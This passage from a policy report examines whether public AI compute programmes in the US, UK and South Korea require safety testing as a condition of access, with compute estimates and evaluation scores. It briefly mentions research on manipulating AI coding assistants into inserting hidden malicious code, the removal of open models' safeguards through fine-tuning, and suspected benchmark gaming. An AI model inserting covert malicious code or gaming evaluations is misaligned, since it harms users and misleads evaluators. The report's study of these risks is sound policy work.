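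The rules have since become broader. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that all users must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Companies may be eligible, and only a few machines require US citizenship. Projects must finish within 12 months and make their research products openly available. Reviewers consider how well a project fits the focus areas, whether the team is ready and experienced, and whether it needs the resources it requests. They have no separate criterion for the harm a finished model could do.

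Smaller projects can apply for a start-up allocation of up to three months with only an online form and an optional one-page document. Staff review applications within two weeks, which leaves little time to look into safety, as with EuroHPC's smallest allocations.

Some of the pilot's machines also belong to ACCESS, NSF's general programme for allocating academic computing time. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires users to report known or suspected security breaches immediately and to obey export-control law. It bars them from using the machines for financial gain or for work outside their approved project. ACCESS, the host centre or the project leader can suspend a user. Pilot users who receive only cloud credits or access to a commercial model may have different terms, set by the provider.

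The ACCESS policy leaves much of the vetting to the project leader, usually a professor. The leader must confirm that each account belongs to the right person and that no federal research-security ban applies to any member of the team. Professors generally know who their students are, but they have few ways to discover a hidden link to a foreign military. The project's deadline also gives them a reason to add people quickly.

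The duty to report incidents protects the machine, as it does at the Discoverer supercomputer in Sofia. The policy does not clearly require a researcher to tell anyone if they learn that criminals are using a model from a finished project. The pilot's own reporting rules cover research progress. In 2024, they required project leaders to send two short updates and a three-page final report.

The secure track protects data more than models. The Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health lead its development, according to the pilot's *Current Opportunities* page. By January 2026, the pilot's resources included a closed environment for statistical analysis of federal data, which Dahan and colleagues describe as "privacy-preserving". Applicants for any part of the pilot must also disclose restricted material, such as export-controlled code or health information. These measures could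 prevent a researcher from taking a government dataset, but the government would not learn from them what a model trained on that dataset can do.

### The operations centre

In September 2025, NSF invited proposals for a centre to run the long-term NAIRR. Its call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offered up to $35 million over five years through a cooperative agreement, a form of federal award in which the agency stays closely involved. The centre must set "appropriate security requirements" for users, partners and resources, and its leaders need experience in cybersecurity and research security. The programme description does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum standard.

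The description also does not make testing users' models one of the centre's tasks, although one of the NAIRR's goals is to advance AI "interpretability, security, and trust". The examples of success measures include patents, new companies and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge the NAIRR. Bidders could propose other measures, so a centre could in principle track how many projects tested a model before releasing it.

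NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) at UC San Diego, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 September 2026 and puts the award at the full $35 million. NSF's announcement and the center's own task list (SDSC, 2026) both concentrate on user support, training and the handover from the pilot. The cooperative agreement may contain further duties, since the solicitation refers to additional award conditions.

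The handover gives NSF a good opportunity to revise the access terms. Within 12 months of the award, the centre must submit a plan for taking over allocations and user support, and NSF's programme office must approve any move to new methods or teams. If the 12 months run from the announcement, the plan is due around September 2027. Adding a safety question to the application form at that stage would take very little work, but it would be harder later, when hundreds of projects are already running under the new rules.

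### Funding safety research and requiring safety tests

The pilot has grown quickly. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams, and by September 2026 NSF was reporting over 800 projects. Neither announcement gives the share devoted to safety research. Anyone could estimate it from the titles and abstracts that the pilot publishes for every project, but they would have to decide whether, for example, a project on the reliability of medical models counts as safety research.

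The share has probably fallen since the first call. Safety was the main theme in 2024. A later list on the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's website, *NAIRR Program*, includes research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of several domain-specific topics, alongside areas such as cancer treatment. The current list no longer uses the word "safety", and the first of its six focus areas combines interpretability, security and trust with AI methods for scientific discovery.

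Two of the five projects that NSF highlights in its two-year review are still clearly relevant. One is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which lets researchers study the internal computations of large language models. The other is MalInstructCoder, which a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. NSF presumably picked the five projects because they make good stories, so this proportion is weak evidence about the whole programme.

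Giving computing time to projects like these helps researchers develop better safety tests, which everyone can use later. With an access condition, the government instead requires each developer to run existing tests in return for computing time. A programme could do both, but the pilot does only the first. Its calls and the ACCESS policy don't require users to test the models they train, to let outsiders test them, or to report harm the models cause.

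Safety research can also need its own conditions. The Louisiana team had to develop a working attack to show that the weakness was real. The pilot's rule that research products must be openly available makes sense for most science, but for an attack tool it would be better to warn the affected companies first and perhaps withhold some details. Responsible researchers often do this anyway, so an access condition would mainly matter for those who don't.

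### How small the allocations are

The best argument against model conditions in the pilot is that its users cannot train anything close to a frontier model. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample request that can be used to check this. The request is for 50,000 GPU hours and 25,000 hours on another type of AI processor, which together cover 200 training runs of about 500 hours each on an Nvidia A100. This is a teaching example, not an average award, but it shows roughly how large a substantial request is.

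An A100 performs about a third as many operations per second as an H100. At 40% of peak speed, the 100,000 A100-hours in the example come to 100,000 × 3,600 × 1.25 × 10^14 = 4.5 × 10^22 operations. Nvidia contributed a similar amount of computing to the programme, at least four of its DGX nodes for a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. A node normally has eight chips, which are assumed to be H100s in the table below. The table's figure for a recent frontier model is the research group Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

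| Allocation or training run | Operations | Multiple of the example request |
|---|---|---|
| One training run in the example | 2 × 10^20 | 0.005 |
| Nvidia's minimum allocation | 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.7 |
| Whole example request | 4.5 × 10^22 | 1 |
| All of Vista, in Texas, for 12 months | 7.7 × 10^24 | 170 |
| EU systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | 220 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 840 |
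| Grok 4 (2025), estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 11,000 |

Vista has 608 H100-class chips, more than any other machine on the pilot's list. Even a user who had all of it for the maximum 12 months would not reach the EU's threshold. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* said in 2024 that requests had no defined upper limit, but the hardware limits them in practice. So the argument is right about training general-purpose models from scratch. A rule requiring every user to run a full set of frontier-model tests would waste a lot of researchers' time.

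As with EuroHPC's Fast Lane, the argument is much weaker for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an open model with 40 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 40 billion × 100 million = 2.4 × 10^19 operations, or about 17 hours on one H100 (in practice, several chips for a shorter time). Researchers have removed the safeguards of open models with far less data. Even a start-up allocation would be more than enough, and the result would have most of the abilities of a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

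Specialised models are another exception. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the reasoning behind the lower threshold still seems sound, because a small model trained on the right biological data could be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. A pilot request a little more than twice the size of the example would reach 10^23 operations.

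Someone who wants to misuse a fine-tuned model can also rent 17 hours on an H100 for less than the price of a good restaurant meal, so conditions in the pilot would stop very few determined criminals. The conditions would be more useful for well-meaning researchers who haven't considered what their model could do once its weights are public. For these researchers, the type of project is a better basis for requiring tests than the number of hours. NSF could ask for tests only when a team plans to weaken a model's safeguards or train it on sensitive biological data, which would exempt most projects.

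### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is a much larger programme. Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department is to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that links its laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, scientific data and AI models. Tech Policy Press lists six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

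Some of the planned machines could train frontier models. In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced two systems at Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice will have 100,000. If a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, Equinox would reach 10^25 operations in about 13 days and Solstice in about 30 hours. The justification that allocations are small, which was available for the pilot, does not apply to these systems.

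The order covers security in much more detail than the pilot's calls do. It requires the energy secretary to run the platform in line with classification rules, federal cybersecurity standards and supply-chain security. Outside partners who use its data, models or computers must follow uniform and strict rules on data access and cybersecurity, including export controls. The department must also set up procedures for vetting and authorising users to the highest standard. The national laboratories already screen foreign nationals before giving them access, so they are better prepared for this than professors are when they take on new doctoral students.

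Most of these provisions direct the department to write rules. The order does not specify how well a laboratory must protect model weights or how quickly a partner must report a break-in. Those details depend on the department's policies and its agreements with each partner.

The Genesis Mission order requires clear policies on who owns, licenses and commercialises the mission's inventions and other intellectual property, including results of experiments directed by AI. It also calls for standard agreements on using data and sharing models. It does not specify who owns a model that a company trains on the platform with federal data.

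Ownership also affects who can evaluate a model. If the government receives a copy of the weights and the right to use them, its scientists can test the model without asking the developer. Under the department's usual terms, outside users who pay the full cost of their computing time can generally keep their data private. Those who pay nothing are expected to publish, and the government gets broad rights to the data they produce. It is less clear whether those rights include a model's weights, and a company would probably want to settle this before it began training.

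The order does not require anyone to test models trained on the platform for dangerous capabilities or alignment. Its evaluation section covers the mission itself, through a yearly report to the president on matters such as the platform's operation, users, scientific results and partnerships. LawAI, a legal research group, sees the order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both useful and harmful ends. Biotechnology is the obvious example, particularly because the order envisages AI systems that help run automated laboratories.

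The security rules somewhat reduce the need for testing. A biological model that only vetted scientists can use inside a national laboratory is much less dangerous than the same model on a public website. That protection ends if a partner removes the model to sell it or publishes the weights. The commercialisation policy would therefore be the best place to require testing, as a condition for moving a model off the platform. The department has relevant experience through its nuclear security agency, which has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test Claude for nuclear-weapons risks.

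### The partners' agreements

In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including the chip makers AMD, Intel and Nvidia and the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The announcement did not include the text of the agreements, so it does not show which partners have duties on security, incident reporting or evaluation. OpenAI described its agreement as a memorandum of understanding, the same weak instrument as in Biden's order on federal land. Detailed obligations would come in later contracts for particular projects.

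The partners also have different roles. When an AI company supplies a finished model to the laboratories, the department is its customer and can ask for test results before using the model. A company that trains a new model on the platform is in the same position as a user of EuroHPC's machines, and the department can set the terms of its access.

Testing conditions are harder to apply when a company helps pay for a machine and receives part of its computing time in return. A department official told Reuters in October 2025 that the department would host two AMD-based systems at Oak Ridge, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. A company could argue that its share is private capacity and that the mission's rules do not cover the models it trains there. As with the gigafactories, a testing condition limited to the public share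 would be easy to avoid. But the department has more leverage than EuroHPC because the machines are in its own laboratories and run on its electricity supply. It could extend the condition to the whole machine in the hosting contract, before the company installs the chips.

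## The UK AI Research Resource

The UK gives researchers and companies free computing time through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a small group of state-funded supercomputers. The grant for the largest machine lists AI safety research among its purposes. The contract for that machine's users is public, so anyone can check what they must do in return for access.

### The machines and the planned expansion

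Two universities run the AIRR. Bristol operates Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Cambridge ran Dawn, a smaller machine with Intel chips, and replaced it in 2026 with Zenith, which it built with AMD and Dell. Cambridge University Hospitals says Dawn supported more than 350 research projects.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, and the science ministry pay for the resource. The ministry responsible was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until 2026, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) took over the programme. The universities buy and host the machines, so they sign the contracts with suppliers and users.

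DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised more than £1 billion to expand the AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, and the figures appear to be for low-precision operations, since Isambard-AI's chips reach about 21 exaFLOPS on Nvidia's most favourable measure. On that basis, the target is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a large European gigafactory must have in its second phase. On the assumptions used earlier for the gigafactories, all of Isambard-AI would take about 53 days to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the expanded AIRR would take less than three days.

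Most of the expansion is still to come. DSIT expected yearly investment to exceed £300 million only in 2029. The government's guidance page, *AI Research Resource* (2025), added a call for cloud access in July 2026. On 7 December, BIST announced £146.8 million in contracts for three British chip companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (EconoTimes, *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms*, 2026). Their systems will go into the AIRR. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers within a year (Salmon, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, 2026).

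### Applying for computing time

The main routes differ in size and in how much scrutiny an application gets.

| Route | Applicants | GPU hours | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Any UK organisation | Up to 10,000 in 3 months | Staff review, access within 2 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium UK businesses | 20,000 in 3 months | Staff review, access within 2 weeks |
| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | UK researchers and developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | Review by other applicants |
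| Sovereign AI (round closed) | UK start-ups | Up to 1 million | Four criteria and due diligence |

For both small routes, staff check whether the project is in scope, whether the AIRR would add value, and whether anyone has raised concerns about the applicant's compliance information (UKRI, 2025; UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). A reviewer could raise a dangerous model under the third check, but nothing in the published guidance prompts reviewers to look for one.

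The largest open route, UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), had four criteria, one of which covered "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" and how the applicant would manage them. An earlier pilot call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, listed criteria similar to the other three, but not this one. UKRI evidently found it easy to add. The 2026 call set no separate minimum score for this criterion, so a strong scientific case could presumably make up for a weak answer.

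The reviewers were other applicants. Each received up to five proposals and had to return the reviews on time or lose their own application. UKRI arranged the pools so that nobody's scores affected their own ranking. It sorted proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery where there were too few hours for every project. Applicants are good judges of whether a project needs a supercomputer, but UKRI did not select them for their knowledge of how people might misuse a model. UKRI and BIST made the final decision, so their staff could still have stopped a project that worried them.

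This matters most for biology. An award of 1.4 million GPU hours provides about 2 × 10^24 operations, which is a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold but 20 times the 10^23 operations that triggered reporting for biological models under President Biden's 2023 order. About 70,000 GPU hours would be enough to reach that lower threshold, and "engineering biology" was one of the call's priority areas. Identifying any danger in such a project would have depended on the fourth criterion and a few fellow applicants.

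### Research security and export controls

Applicants must also complete an unscored section on trusted research and innovation, UKRI's programme for protecting research from misuse through collaborations. The section covers who is taking part and where the knowledge might go, much like the user screening at the gigafactories.

According to STFC's *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), a set of slides on Isambard's design, a project's leader can invite colleagues to join once UKRI and the ministry have approved the project. Like the American pilot, the system therefore relies partly on project leaders, such as professors and company founders, to know whom they are letting in.

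The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms* make the user's institution "wholly responsible" for complying with British and American export controls and with the National Security and Investment Act, which lets the government block sensitive takeovers and transfers of technology. The institution vouches for the answers it gave in any due-diligence check, and it may send and receive data only from approved locations. These rules could stop someone from passing a model to a sanctioned laboratory, but they do not require anyone to assess what the model can do.

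### What Isambard-AI's users sign

Users accept the terms on their institution's behalf when they first log in. The table shows the clauses in the version online in April 2026 that are closest to the four obligations.

| Subject | Duty or power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI rules | Users follow UK AI law and government guidance, and the EU AI Act where relevant | No particular test |
| Incidents | Users report leaked passwords and any compromise of the system's security | No clear duty to report harm from a finished model |
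| Model weights | Users protect their own accounts and material | The centre's liability is normally capped at £1,000 |
| Release | Users share useful results with the public | No test before release |
| Information | Users answer reasonable questions about their material | Only to check compliance, trace faults or meet official demands |
| Sanctions | The centre can suspend or end access | Little effect once the hours are used |

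The terms require users to run any AI "in accordance with any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law". The UK has no general AI statute and most official guidance is voluntary, but this clause makes following it a contractual duty. If the government published guidance on testing models before release, Bristol could argue that its users already had to follow it. Users might answer that the clause covers only how AI runs on the machine. For details of the rules, the terms refer users to the Office for AI, which the government absorbed into DSIT in 2024.

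The terms define a user's "Material" broadly enough to include a model trained on Isambard-AI. Bristol may share details of this material with UKRI, or with public authorities that require them. On a generous reading, UKRI could use this provision to obtain the results of a developer's safety tests, and perhaps the model's weights. This is the closest the terms come to evaluation access, but they do not specify when that access would be given or how deep it would go. They also would not oblige a developer to run new tests.

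Bristol can end a user's access if their work poses a security risk to the system "or any third party". The reference to third parties might cover a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. But ending access would only have an effect if Bristol discovered the problem while the user still needed the machine, and the terms don't require users to run the tests that would reveal it.

Protecting the weights is largely up to the user. Bristol promises to take reasonable steps against loss or corruption of users' material but disclaims liability for either. It allows work up to OFFICIAL, the lowest level of British government classification, and makes users responsible for any extra controls for more sensitive material at that level. The centre controls logins through verified institutional accounts and sometimes a second check. But a start-up whose model was stolen could expect very little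 compensation, and £1,000 gives the university almost no financial reason to invest in stronger protection. The separate acceptable use policy "strongly" encourages, but does not require, users to report breaches of the centre's security policies.

Users must make their results freely available and may not use the machine commercially. The release requirement, like the American pilot's similar rule, is a poor fit for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The terms are also hard to reconcile with UKRI's offer of hours to companies developing products "prior to market launch". These companies may have separate agreements, or the terms may have changed. By August 2026, the menu on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *End User License Terms* page no longer listed the schedules containing the grant conditions and the project description, which had set out the ban on commercial gain.

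UKRI adds its own award terms, which it sends to successful applicants with the offer letter. These terms do not appear to be public, and they may require a final report or set conditions on models. The open access guidance describes the process only until the project leader logs in, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asks about safety when a project's computing hours run out.

### The grant and the supply contracts

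The grant that paid for Isambard-AI runs from October 2023 to December 2029 and gives Bristol duties of its own. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4* describes one purpose as enabling "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". Safety research is therefore an intended use of the machine, but this does not make safety testing a condition for other users.

In the detailed grant terms, set out in Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 1*, Bristol and UKRI acknowledge that running AI supercomputers raises ethical and legal challenges, and they accept joint responsibility for bringing ethical issues in "the Project" to the relevant regulator or approval body. The definition of the Project covers buying the machine, running it and managing access, but expressly excludes the research that users do on it. The clause would therefore not cover a worrying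 model unless the problem lay in the decision to admit its developer.

UKRI may inspect Bristol's records to check how it spent the grant. It can also have Bristol request information from other companies, but only as far as Bristol's contracts with them allow. Whether UKRI can examine HPE, which supplied the machine, therefore depends on Bristol's supply contract. Bristol must use "reasonable endeavours" to make such companies follow the same conditions, which is a weak form of flow-down. These passages concern money, so a right to audit HPE's security would need a clause elsewhere. The published terms are an excerpt that skips from section 3 to section 7, and the missing sections could include such a clause.

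The three new chip contracts raise the same question. Each new type of chip needs its own low-level software, which can contain undiscovered weaknesses, and the systems will join a resource that holds other people's models and data. A performance clause giving the government the right to inspect that software would be reasonable, and the supplier could comply without help from users.

### The AI Security Institute's share

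The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the government body that tests advanced models. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, helped DSIT and Bristol establish Isambard-AI, according to the trade association techUK (2024). The government promised the institute priority access when it announced the investment in November 2023. Isambard-AI's grant terms list the taskforce among the public bodies the machine is meant to serve and rule out any commercial outcome from its use.

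DSIT renewed the promise in the roadmap, whose ten-point plan guarantees "dedicated compute access" for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. The guarantee includes no percentage or number of hours, so AISI cannot easily show that it has received too little, and the government can change AISI's share as demand grows.

It is also unclear how much the institute uses the machines to test other developers' models. To run a model in Bristol, AISI needs a copy of the weights, which leading companies rarely give to outsiders. It usually tests closed models remotely on the developer's servers, which takes little of its own computing power. The AIRR is better suited to open-weight models, which AISI can download and modify, and to research on test methods. These uses fit the role described in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the 2023 founding document, but neither the ten-point plan nor the grant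 terms specify how the institute should divide its time.

The Isambard-AI terms and the published application guidance do not require AIRR users to give AISI access to their models. AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and a company that trains a model on the government's supercomputer can apparently refuse one. Adding an access requirement to the award terms would be simple, since UKRI and BIST approve every large project and AISI is also part of government. AISI would need enough staff to use this access, so it might request it only for the few projects each year that involve large models or sensitive biology.

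AISI supports alignment research mainly through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with £15 million and several partners. Amazon Web Services offered the researchers up to £5 million in cloud credits. At £2 to £3 per GPU hour, that would buy around two million hours, or twice the maximum for a single Sovereign AI start-up. AISI has not announced how many hours researchers have received. The credits are for Amazon's machines, so they don't use the AIRR's capacity. Like the American pilot, the credits support safety research but do not require safety tests.

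### Computing time and investment for start-ups

The Sovereign AI Unit is a £500 million government programme that buys shares in British AI companies and gives them computing time. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes awards of up to a million GPU hours. That is about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Such a model would be well behind the frontier but still a serious general-purpose model.

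Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for awarding computing hours: strategic relevance to the UK, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for computing power. Companies undergo due diligence and must obey the law, and the offer specifically mentions copyright. It does not list a safety test, a plan for managing misuse or a duty to let AISI examine the model. Its focus areas do include "trust & assurance", as well as dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications.

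On paper, a start-up therefore faces fewer questions about the risks of its model than a university team that applied through the open access call, though it may face more about its owners and finances. Small companies could choose either route but not both, so one that did not want to answer the responsible-research question could avoid it. The due diligence might cover model risk in practice, but the unit has not published a list of its checks.

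The unit could impose stronger conditions than UKRI because it also invests. A shareholder can keep rights for as long as it owns the shares, whereas a computing centre loses its leverage once the allocated hours are used. An investment agreement could, for example, require the company to notify AISI before releasing a model above a certain size. The agreements are private, and the public criteria do not show whether any contain such a clause. The government also has a conflict of interest, because it gains financially when a company it partly owns releases a model quickly.

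High demand gives the unit a strong bargaining position. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours. Supplying that many hours would take all of Isambard-AI's capacity for almost 17 months. A full award is worth €2 million at €2 an hour, the higher price assumed earlier for a gigafactory, so few start-ups would turn one down to avoid a modest set of tests.

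The unit also runs a £100 million scheme to buy new AI products for the public sector. In one of the scheme's first four challenges, the unit asks companies for better ways to manage the risks of AI agents, including cybersecurity risks. The government could later require users of its computing resources to adopt the safety tools it pays for through the scheme.

### The government's reasons and its critics

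The government presents the AIRR mainly as a source of growth and scientific progress. The roadmap describes the older public systems as routinely oversubscribed, with access that is "unclear, inconsistent, and often closed to new entrants". UKRI designed Rapid Access to involve a "minimum amount of friction". Ministers have also generally preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI where people use it, which leaves less reason to control models during training.

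These are good reasons for a short form when a company wants 20,000 hours within two weeks, but they are weaker for the largest projects. The open access call left more than five weeks between the deadline and the earliest start date, enough time for someone to read a testing plan.

Published criticism from industry concerns capacity and planning more than model safety. In *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the association techUK complained that the expansion did not seem to be based on a deeper understanding of the country's needs. The government has since commissioned a study from the consultancy Technopolis. Salmon reports that the study forecasts British demand rising from 33–40 billion H100 hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. This partly answers the complaint, although Technopolis warns that its survey probably over-represents existing users of the national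 machines.

techUK welcomed the roadmap itself but found too little detail on how it would bring together talent, infrastructure and governance. The best reply is an evaluation that BIST published in November 2026. Its authors, the consultancy London Economics, called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and counted 414 projects at 43 universities. They also saw signs that demand was starting to run into the limits of the system. That supports the government on delivery, but a fast launch and satisfied users reveal little about whether the access rules would catch a dangerous project.

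According to the Technopolis study, national programmes meet only about 15% of British demand for advanced computing, and companies make heavy use of commercial clouds. A developer could therefore avoid the access terms by paying for its own hours, which is a fair argument against relying on them. But the companies with the least money are the most likely to need free hours and the least likely to have a safety team that would run the tests anyway.

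## National model programmes in South Korea and India

South Korea and India both pay for computing power that domestic companies use to build large language models. South Korea supports several teams at once and drops some at regular reviews, while India gave each chosen developer an allocation for its project. Regular reviews give a government more opportunities to test models and drop developers that do badly. South Korea has used its reviews to enforce a rule about where a model's weights come from, but it has not announced a comparable rule on safety.

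### The South Korean contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest to develop a domestic foundation model, a large general model that other companies can build on. Koreans usually call the contest Dokpamo, an abbreviation of its Korean name. In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams from 15 applicants, after reviewing documents and hearing presentations from ten of them, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The team leaders were Naver Cloud, part of the country's main search company; SK Telecom, a telecoms operator; LG AI Research; NC AI, an offshoot of a games company; and Upstage, a start-up.

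The teams receive AI chips, jointly purchased training data, money to build and process their own data, and the title of "K-AI company". *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes competitive reviews every six months until 2027 that gradually reduce the number of teams.

The ministry originally planned to give each team about 500 Nvidia B200 chips, rising to 1,000 or more for the teams that remained after eliminations. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* reports 1,000 chips for the three teams left after the second round. This is presumably the number per team, because a shared total of 1,000 would give each team fewer chips than the planned starting number. If a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s, each team has about 2,300 H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions used earlier for the gigafactories,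 these could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in six months, more than the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

The ministry leases the chips and passes them on to the teams, so it deals directly with the companies that train the models. It could require testing in its agreements with them without a flow-down clause. Those agreements do not appear to be public.

### Two rounds of cuts

The first round ended on 15 January 2026. LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry cut NC AI for its low score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to continue, but the ministry cut it too for failing to meet the contest's independence rule. The ministry had planned to cut only one team, so it reopened a place, which the start-up Motif Technologies won.

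In August, the ministry cut Motif and kept the other three (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It plans to choose two finalists in early 2027 (Park, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

The table shows the maximum points in both rounds and each team's second-round scores, which come from *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026).

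| Part of the evaluation | Maximum, round one | Maximum, round two | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmarks | 30 | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| State tests, including safety | 10 | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users | 25 | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public | None | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
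| Total | 100 | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

For the international benchmarks, the ministry used a mix of tests in round one and a single index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in round two. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, ran the state tests. In round two, the ten outside experts gave up to 10 points for a team's strategy and technology, 10 for its results and plans, and 15 for its expected contribution to the wider economy and AI industry. The professional users were mostly heads of AI start-ups.

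Motif finished last despite having by far the best result on the international index. A vice minister explained that the company had done worse than the others on usability (Money Today, *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?*, 2026). Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The ministry promised a decision within 15 days (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026).

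The ministry published the full scores only under pressure. After the first round, it released the best result in each category and some averages, arguing that complete rankings could harm the companies. After the second, it initially withheld even the top scores. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the ministry released them two days later, after complaints about secrecy in a publicly funded project. It published the complete table on 27 August, after Motif asked for it and the other teams agreed.

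### What the safety score is worth

The state tests cover safety. In round one, the NIA and South Korea's AI Safety Institute jointly assessed reliability and safety, according to Digital Today. The institute opened in November 2024 to evaluate AI risks and research ways to reduce them. It also aims to make Korean AI companies more competitive, according to its *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*. Kim's account of the second round credits only the NIA, so it is unclear whether the institute took part again.

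Kim lists eight subjects for the second round: mathematics, general knowledge, understanding long texts, following instructions, Korean, reliability, safety and "social safety". If they had equal weight, the two safety subjects would together be worth 3.75 of the 100 points (15 × 2/8). The real weights were probably unequal, because Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom (732.4 against 728.7) but received fewer points for it.

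A score of this size could hardly have changed the outcome. Full marks in all eight subjects would have raised Motif's total to 68.1, still below LG's 69.0. LG would have had to lose 3.2 points to tie with Motif, which under equal weights means scoring close to zero on both safety subjects. A team that lost all 3.75 points available on those two subjects could have recovered them by scoring 15 points more on the international index, which is less than the gap between Motif and LG on that index.

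The ministry has not announced a minimum safety score. In January, a reporter asked whether there had been a failing threshold from the start. As quoted in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the vice minister discussed the aims of the contest and did not mention a threshold. The agreements with the teams may contain further conditions.

The published results list the subjects of the safety tests but not the questions, so it is also hard to tell what the tests measure. Developers' own tests give some indication of what "safety" usually means in South Korea. LG AI Research reports that its second-round model, K-EXAONE 2.0, averaged 94.6 on two tests, one on compliance with Korean and international safety standards and the other on geopolitically sensitive topics. Tests like these mostly check whether a model handles harmful or delicate requests properly. They provide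 little evidence about its alignment, or about whether it could help an expert carry out a cyberattack.

Teams can also train for a known test. During the second round, some people in the industry suspected that teams had tuned their models to the international index, after a US data company reportedly offered to raise their scores. Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. But an industry source quoted in Seo (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, pointed out that the firm sees only a model's answers, not its training. The same problem would affect a safety test with real consequences, though the NIA could reduce it by keeping the questions secret and replacing them each round.

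The ministry has a separate safety evaluation that it could add to the contest. In December 2025, the ministry, the AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, tested Kakao's Kanana model. Kanana did better than models of similar size from Meta and Mistral, according to Edaily. Kakao was not one of the contest's teams, so the result did not affect anyone's supply of chips.

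### A pass-or-fail rule on independence

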